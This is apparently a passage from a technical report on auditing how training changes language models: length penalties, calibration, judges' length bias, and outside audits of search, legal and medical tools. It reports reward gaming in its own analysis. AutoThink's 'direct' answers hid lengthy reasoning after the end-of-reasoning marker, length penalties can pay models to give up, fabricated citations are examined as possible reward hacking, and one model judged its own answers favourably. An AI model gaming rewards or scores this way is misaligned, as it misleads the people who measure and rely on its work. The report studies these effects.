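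"Unfamiliar" in these studies means only that the questions differ from those used in the calibration training. TriviaQA and GSM8K had been public for years before the models were built, so the models may have seen some of the answers in their original training text. Questions written after the models were built avoid this problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues included problems from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the 2026 problems appeared after Qwen3-8B's release. With the combined reward, ECE was 0.20, 0.23 and 0.23 for the three years. There is no sign that calibration was much worse on the new problems, but each year's competition has only 30 problems, too few to reveal a small decline even with 32 answers to each.

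## Whether shorter answers keep what mattered

Counting tokens shows whether training made a model's output shorter, but an audit has to check what was lost. The likely loss depends on which part the developer wanted to shorten. A shorter final answer saves the reader time but may leave out something the reader needed. Shorter reasoning before the answer saves computing time. Many readers never look at the reasoning, so the main risk is that the answer is wrong more often.

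### Counting the facts that are left

In an invented example, an answer makes 20 claims and the sources support 16 of them. After training with a length penalty, the model answers the same question with 5 claims, and the sources support all of them. *Precision*, the share of claims that the sources support, has risen from 0.80 to 1.00. *Recall* is the share of the wanted facts that the answer contains. If the reader wanted 16 supported facts, it has fallen from 1.00 to 0.31. The F1 score combines the two:

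F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| After training | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this way of scoring long answers, called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts a reader wants. The choice of K can decide which answer scores higher. In the example, the short answer has the higher F1 when K is six or less, and the long one does when K is seven or more.

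F1@K also counts every supported fact equally. A shortened answer about a medicine could drop the maximum dose and score the same as one that dropped a fact about the medicine's history instead. An auditor can avoid this by listing the facts each question requires before seeing any answers, and reporting recall on that list separately. Recall would also have shown that content was lost in the earlier case where answers shrank under a faithfulness reward.

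### What a length penalty pays for

A model can satisfy a length penalty by dropping needed content, stopping its reasoning too early, refusing, or moving text to a part of the output that the penalty doesn't count. The formula shows which of these to expect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, give the usual form as

score = correctness + length term

Their own experiments at Nvidia use the simplest length penalty, truncation, which gives a score of 0 to any response longer than a limit. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) subtracts 0.5 × length / maximum length from the score of every response, right or wrong. The formula at the start of this report, 1 − γ × length, applies only to correct responses.

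Some confidence rewards score giving up higher than trying, and an auditor can check these formulas for the same flaw. With γ at 0.0001, a correct response of more than 10,000 tokens scores below zero, lower than a wrong one. This could matter because one model in the *DLER* experiments averaged 13,241 tokens on hard competition problems before training. A smaller γ or a cap on the penalty removes the problem.

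When the length penalty also applies to wrong responses, a model that gives up at once scores about 0. An attempt that uses the full allowed length has an expected score of p − 0.5, where p is the chance of being right, so it beats giving up only if p is above 50%. For an attempt half as long, the threshold is 25%. With truncation, giving up never has a higher expected score than trying, but a correct answer that comes after the cutoff gets no credit.

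Even a small γ can put strong pressure on the model to write shorter responses, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct, four with 500 tokens and four with 2,000. With γ at 0.0001, the short responses score 0.95 and the long ones 0.80, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If γ is ten times smaller, the scores become 0.995 and 0.98, but the advantages are still +1 and −1.

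If four of the eight responses are wrong and the correct ones are split evenly between short and long, the advantages are about +1.2 for short correct responses, +0.8 for long correct ones and −1.0 for wrong ones. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest on questions the model always gets right. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance.

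### Text that moves instead of disappearing

Some developers train *hybrid* models, which decide for each question whether to reason first or answer directly, and give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, AutoThink, in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*. AutoThink's developers counted a response as direct if it began with the marker that ends the reasoning part, but the model often produced that marker first and then reasoned anyway. After the first stage of training, its "direct" answers to 2024 AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses that reasoned openly.

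As a remedy, Gan and colleagues limit direct answers to each question to twice the average length of the final solutions that follow open reasoning. A direct answer over the limit scores −2 even if it is correct. With this rule, direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens. But the model answered only 1.7% of those problems directly, so nearly all of the reduction in tokens came from shorter reasoning.

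A cap on reasoning can have a similar effect without any training. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) limited reasoning to 500 tokens on a set of maths problems, but the full responses often ran to about 2,000 tokens. They were longer than with a limit of 1,000 because the models wrote much longer solutions after the reasoning stopped. An auditor should therefore count everything the model writes and report the lengths of the reasoning and the solution separately.

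### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained several models on competition mathematics with a truncation limit, usually 4,000 tokens, and compared them with models from other teams. The averages in the table cover five sets of maths problems, and each model answered every problem 16 times.

| Model | MATH accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
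|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before training | 93.6 | 55.4 | 68.0 | 7,747 |
| … with LC-R1 | 90.7 | 50.2 | 65.3 | 3,671 |
| … with AdaptThink | 91.4 | 53.1 | 66.7 | 5,334 |
| … with DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 2,405 |
| Nemotron-8B, before training | 95.4 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 5,996 |
| … with DLER | 95.0 | 63.5 | 73.4 | 2,735 |

DLER cut the output of the DeepSeek model by 69%, and accuracy rose on all five test sets. The two methods it was compared with shortened the output less and lost accuracy on most sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the result more to the training algorithm than to the length penalty. With ordinary GRPO and truncation, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they scaled the advantages by the spread across the whole batch of questions instead of each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps.

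DLER also skips questions on which all 16 responses earn the same score. For nearly half of the questions early in training, all 16 responses scored zero, mostly because they ran past the length limit. So whether a given penalty does harm can vary between training runs.

An average can hide a loss, as in the Nemotron results, where average accuracy didn't change but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 2.9 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a fall of that size could be chance. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces unstable scores to problems that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and recommends repeated runs, especially on small test sets.

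Comparing a trained model only with its base model can also hide accuracy lost to a length penalty, because training on thousands of maths problems improves accuracy by itself and can offset the loss. Mu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with no reward for brevity and length limits that rose in stages to 24,576 tokens. It reached 40.5% on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same collection of problems with their length-penalty method, DLER. Its score rose from 29.8% to 34.4%, using 3,551 tokens per response. The two runs differed in other ways, so the six-point gap is only a rough indication of the accuracy lost to the penalty.

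Gurung and colleagues include the better control, a model trained the same way but without the penalty. Their models had to say whether a short story contains a plot hole.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.3 | 400 |
| Correctness only | 88.7 | 115 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 91.9 | 17 |

Most of the reduction in tokens came before the penalty, so the penalty did not cause all of it. The test set had about 62 stories, so the gain in accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9% is a difference of two stories. The result is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but not evidence of an improvement.

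Accuracy on a yes-or-no question is also weak evidence that the output is still useful. Seventeen tokens leave almost no room to explain where the plot hole is, which an editor would want to know. An algorithm used language models to insert the plot holes, so the trained model may have learned to recognise the algorithm's edits. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no training on this task, scored only 63%.

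A model can drop its reasoning even when the reward is only for the final answer and its format. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Late in training, its responses became very long and its rewards dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to 9 tokens, and the rewards recovered. Responses that short are enough for someone who needs only the prediction, but they leave out the reasons for it.

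### Which responses became shorter

A drop in average length may come mostly from wrong responses. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used an average of 3,204 tokens for correct responses to one set of maths problems and 10,436 for wrong ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training shortened responses by 30% to 60% with little loss of accuracy, mainly by shortening the wrong ones. In DLER, the average number of reasoning steps on AIME 2024 also fell more in wrong responses (from 736 to 131) than in correct ones (from 245 to 108). Auditors should report the change in length separately for correct and wrong responses.

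Hard questions lead to both longer responses and more errors, so the link between brevity and accuracy doesn't show that shortening a response would make it more accurate. Fatemi and colleagues take this link as a sign that long reasoning often isn't needed. To test whether shortening responses improves accuracy, an auditor has to compare responses of different lengths to questions of similar difficulty.

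*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often Qwen3 models answered them correctly. Response length mattered mainly on questions the models got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct responses and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. The paper also reports that rewarding brevity directly can make output longer or repetitive.

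The best length also depends on how people use the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that the accuracy of single responses peaks at an intermediate length in maths and coding. But the most common answer among many samples kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, even where single responses had stopped improving. Shortening responses could therefore reduce the accuracy of a product that takes a majority vote, even if it doesn't harm one that samples once.

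### Results by difficulty and on unfamiliar tasks

Suppose 80% of the questions in a test are easy. After training, accuracy rises from 95% to 97% on the easy questions and falls from 40% to 30% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy falls only from 84.0% to 83.6%, although the model answers a quarter fewer hard questions correctly.

In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME problems. The paper's own method, which spreads the penalty unevenly over the steps, used 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 for an even spread. Both had an average accuracy of 53.4%.

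Other developers adjust the length penalty for each question. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct responses by the model's success rate on that question, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, correct responses to a question the model gets right a quarter of the time receive a quarter of the full penalty. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) shortened responses on easy problems but lengthened them on hard ones, where accuracy improved. The total token count alone would not show that responses to hard problems had become longer.

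A single figure that combines accuracy and length is a poor substitute for results by difficulty. Gan and colleagues use *token efficiency*, which is accuracy divided by the square root of the number of tokens. If a model halves its length, this measure barely changes even if accuracy falls from 40% to 28%. One version of AdaptThink, trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had an efficiency of 0.50, up from 0.33 for the base model, although its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 36.1%.

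An audit also needs tasks unlike those in training, because a model that learns to be brief on maths problems may also be brief on tasks that need more detail. Liu and colleagues' five main test sets are all mathematics, like their training data. Gan and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar tasks and report that it had the best token efficiency there, but showing that accuracy held requires separate figures for accuracy and length.

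### Judges that favour long answers

A judge asked to choose between two open-ended answers tends to prefer the longer one, partly because longer answers often contain more of what people want. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that gains in reward during training on human preferences came largely from longer answers. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting models. But the judges in the rubric audit described earlier, who worked without a rubric and rated conciseness separately, marked long answers down.

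*Length-controlled win rates* are meant to correct for this preference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), who proposed them in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that model A wins = difference between the models + effect of the length difference + effect of the question

They then set the length term to zero and calculate how often A would win if both answers were equally long. When they asked one version of GPT-4 for concise or verbose answers, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the ranking of models and one based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

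The length correction assumes that the effect of length is a bias in the judge, not a sign of better content. This is a serious weakness when auditing shortened answers. Suppose a trained model wins 40% of comparisons with its base model, which is a log-odds of −0.4, and the fitted length effect accounts for −0.6. Removing that effect leaves +0.2, a win rate of 55%. But if half of the effect reflects useful facts missing from the short answers, only −0.3 should be removed, which gives a win rate of about 48%, so the full correction would make a small loss look like a gain.

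If the trained model's answers are nearly always much shorter than the base model's, few pairs have similar lengths, so the length-corrected figure is mostly extrapolation. A more direct test is to ask the base model for answers as short as the trained model's and compare the two sets. If the trained model's answers are better, it has learned to choose better what to keep. The auditor should still compare the short answers with the original long ones to find out whether the short ones leave out something the reader needed.

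### Whether readers can still do what they came to do

The best test would give some readers the full answers and others the shortened ones, then check whether both groups can complete a task. Few such tests exist. Studies of length-penalized training usually measure accuracy and token counts, and even studies of shorter final answers often don't test them on readers. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) recommends short answers for factual questions but acknowledges that the ideal length varies from person to person and that shortening suits creative writing and important decisions less well.

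The closest human evidence comes from Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions, ranging from 42 to 150 words. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% intervals for the wrong answers.

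| Answer | Short (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25 (13–42) | 54 (36–71) | 31 (17–49) |
| Correct | 72 | 81 | 80 |

People seemed to catch errors most often in medium-length answers. But the study had only seven wrong answers, two or three at each of three lengths, and each was for a different question, so the questions could explain the pattern. The study also tested whether people notice errors, and didn't compare full answers with shortened versions of them.

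*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports several problems from pilot studies that tested how well readers understood simplified texts. People who could consult a long text while answering tended to search it instead of trying to understand it. Written responses were often too brief to use, and people who already knew the subject could answer from their own knowledge.

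To test shortened answers, researchers could give readers multiple-choice questions about unfamiliar subjects and randomly assign each reader the long or short version of the answers. Some questions should depend on details that a length penalty is likely to remove, such as exceptions and warnings. The test should also record time, since a reader who finishes in half the time may accept a slightly lower success rate. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80% takes about 200 readers per version if each reader completes one task, by the formula used earlier for human audits.

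## Outside audits of released systems

An outside auditor can usually send a released system questions, save the answers and check how often sources support them, how often they are right and whether stated confidence matches accuracy. But the auditor normally gets only one of the four numbers in the difference-in-differences, the gold measure after training, because the developer keeps the training score and the base model.

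### Four search engines in 2023

Many later audits resemble an early one, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The 34 raters used the "according to" test described earlier. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, so a sentence without a citation counts as a failure. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. The last column of the table is BLEU, which measures how closely the answers matched the wording of the supporting text.

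| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 | 31.3 |

Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Raters, who scored usefulness before checking any citations, found the systems with more precise citations less useful. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on four systems whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. With four data points, a correlation that strong occurs by chance about one time in 25.

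The researchers suspect that copying explains the pattern. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the copied statements didn't answer the question. Across the four systems, overlap with the source correlated at 0.80 with precision, but with so few data points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. The copying experiments described earlier are better evidence that copying raises support rates. This audit can't show whether training made Bing Chat copy, because Bing Chat's instructions or search results might have had the same effect.

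### Search tools in 2025 and 2026

Later audits still find many unsupported statements. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined public search engines and deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The tests used different questions and scoring, so the higher figures aren't evidence of progress.

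A better way to measure change is to ask one product the same questions twice. The start-up Oumi did this for the New York Times with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran the first round in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and the second in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives these results for the 158 questions that could be compared:

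| Result | Gemini 2 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52 | 38 |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37 | 56 |
| Incorrect | 11 | 6 |

Overviews became more accurate, but full support became less common. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 14-point fall in full support but could easily produce a five-point rise in accuracy.

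Full support could have fallen even if Gemini 3's individual sentences are no less faithful. Longer overviews alone could lower it. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being supported, an overview with two claims has full support 64% of the time and one with three claims 51%. Google may also have changed the search step or the way it displays sources. Oumi could see only the cited text fragments, so a claim it marked as unsupported may have come from elsewhere on the page.

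Oumi judged support with its own unreleased model, and it sells tools for building such models. Its staff checked the model's judgments by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found few errors. Google said the study had "serious holes" and that its questions, which came from SimpleQA, contain errors and don't resemble real searches. Outsiders could repeat the audit with another judge, but only on the version of AI Overviews that Google is running that day.

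### Legal and medical tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw AI was right on 58% of them and Lexis+ AI on 64%. The published error counts imply that a tool answering "no" every time would have scored between about 55% and 60%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions.

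STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. Many of its apparent errors turned out to be omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over months. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not check the two commercial products' errors in the same way, so the fair comparison is with STARA's original 83%. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw AI, which limited input to 300 characters.

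Newer models aren't reliably better at citing real sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of invented references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, also current at the time, ranked at the opposite end from GPT-5-mini. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not consistently decline. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count can rise even if the error rate falls, because it also depends on how many people use these tools and how often courts notice the errors.

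The largest recent medical comparison is more favourable to a specialised product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The physicians didn't know which system wrote each answer. Each system's accuracy score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.

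OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own users and sent out the surveys. Its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench. Length also mattered, since every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so their ratings of source quality are weak evidence of grounding. Because the physicians only chose between answers, the results don't show how often any system was wrong.

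Feng and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to three of the models, which generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. A rank correlation with the physicians, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Combining the three gave −0.07. The exact values mean little because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent ones changes the correlation by 0.33. Still, the result is another reason not to rely on a panel of models alone.

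Outside audits are also slow to produce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the few studies of legal AI each cover particular tools and tasks at one point in time, while the tools change quickly.

### Fabricated citations before and after training

Some developers publish the weights of a base model along with checkpoints from later stages of its training. Outsiders can then compare the model before and after training, as Khan and Bhuyan did with search agents. They can't do this with a closed product, because the company releases only the finished model. Comparing two finished models doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the models may also differ in size, data and other ways.

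In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used such checkpoints to test whether training makes models invent citations. It might do so if scorers favour answers that look well sourced without checking whether the sources exist. He registered his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

The main study covered three series of open models, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each series included a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), a version after DPO and a final release. All twelve checkpoints answered 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine, each under four prompts. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, so answers without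 citations did not count as fabricated.

One hypothesis was that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions. A model can't easily recall the source in either the obscure or the unanswerable group, so a difference between those groups would suggest a cause other than poor memory. Fabrication on obscure questions did rise, from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as much on the well-known ones. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected difference. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%, but the difference still did not appear.

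The other main hypothesis held up better. It predicted that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in trained models than in base models.

| Prompt | Base models: fabricated (%) | Trained models: fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0 | 34.2 |
| Question plus a request for at least two citations | 0.8 | 73.7 |

Trained models also fabricated 28 points more when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer with no mention of sources, so length alone can't explain the effect. The fall in base models is less certain, because one of the added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why.

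The original base models also had fewer opportunities to fabricate, because they seldom cited anything.

| Stage | Answers with a citation: Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) | OLMo 13B (%) | Odds of fabrication relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 10.0 |
| DPO | 79.8 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 17.1 |
| Final release | 80.3 | 84.2 | 76.3 | 17.0 |

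Most of the increase had already happened after supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate examples rather than to raise a score. This weakens the case that rewards caused the fabrication. The models may have learned to include sources in their answers, and to provide them when asked, without being able to recall real ones. Naboulsi says his experiment can't distinguish this kind of compliance from reward hacking.

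He also built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It rated the final OLMo release higher than the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A scorer that counts citations would therefore favour the trained models, but these results don't show that their developers used one.

The rates are rough. A language model with web access classified most of the doubtful citations. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, with no second labeller, about 22% of the citations that the model and the databases had marked as fabricated were real. The model's threshold for marking a citation as fabricated also dropped partway through the study, though he found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. These errors are unlikely to account for a rise from 5% to 57%.

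The study is therefore good evidence that training as a whole made these models invent more citations, partly because it led them to cite works in the first place. It doesn't show that a reward was responsible. Testing that would require training the same base model twice, changing only whether the reward checks that cited works exist.

### What developers disclose

Developers have the base models and checkpoints that outsiders lack, but the system cards they publish with new models mostly compare one release with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can show that a newer model is better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single training step.

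The published figures on hallucination also depend heavily on the test. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. An AI model with web access graded the answers. The figures would be stronger evidence if OpenAI showed that it hadn't used scores from a similar grader in training. *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a blog post, gives Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, down from 12.2%, but doesn't name the test, so readers can't compare that rate with the earlier figures.

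Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview helpfully counts "unsure" answers separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of multilingual factual questions and unsure on 55.2%. The summary calls this well calibrated, but these figures don't include the model's stated confidence. If all the remaining answers were right, the model was correct on about 73% of the questions it attempted. The figures don't show how many of the questions it was unsure about it could have answered. On questions with false premises, it scored 80% for honesty, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had made the test harder, so neither score is comparable with those in earlier cards.

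OpenAI's card has similar warnings. It built some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and the newer model has an advantage over the models that failed in those conversations. OpenAI also says that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch. Nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, it corrected the model's HealthBench results because the test had been misconfigured.

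Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks such as HealthBench, but not tests built from private conversations. If their score differs from the original, the product may have changed, the settings may differ or the original result may have been wrong. Dated model versions and published outputs would help them tell which explanation is right. To find out which training step changed a property, they would also need the checkpoints from before and after each step.
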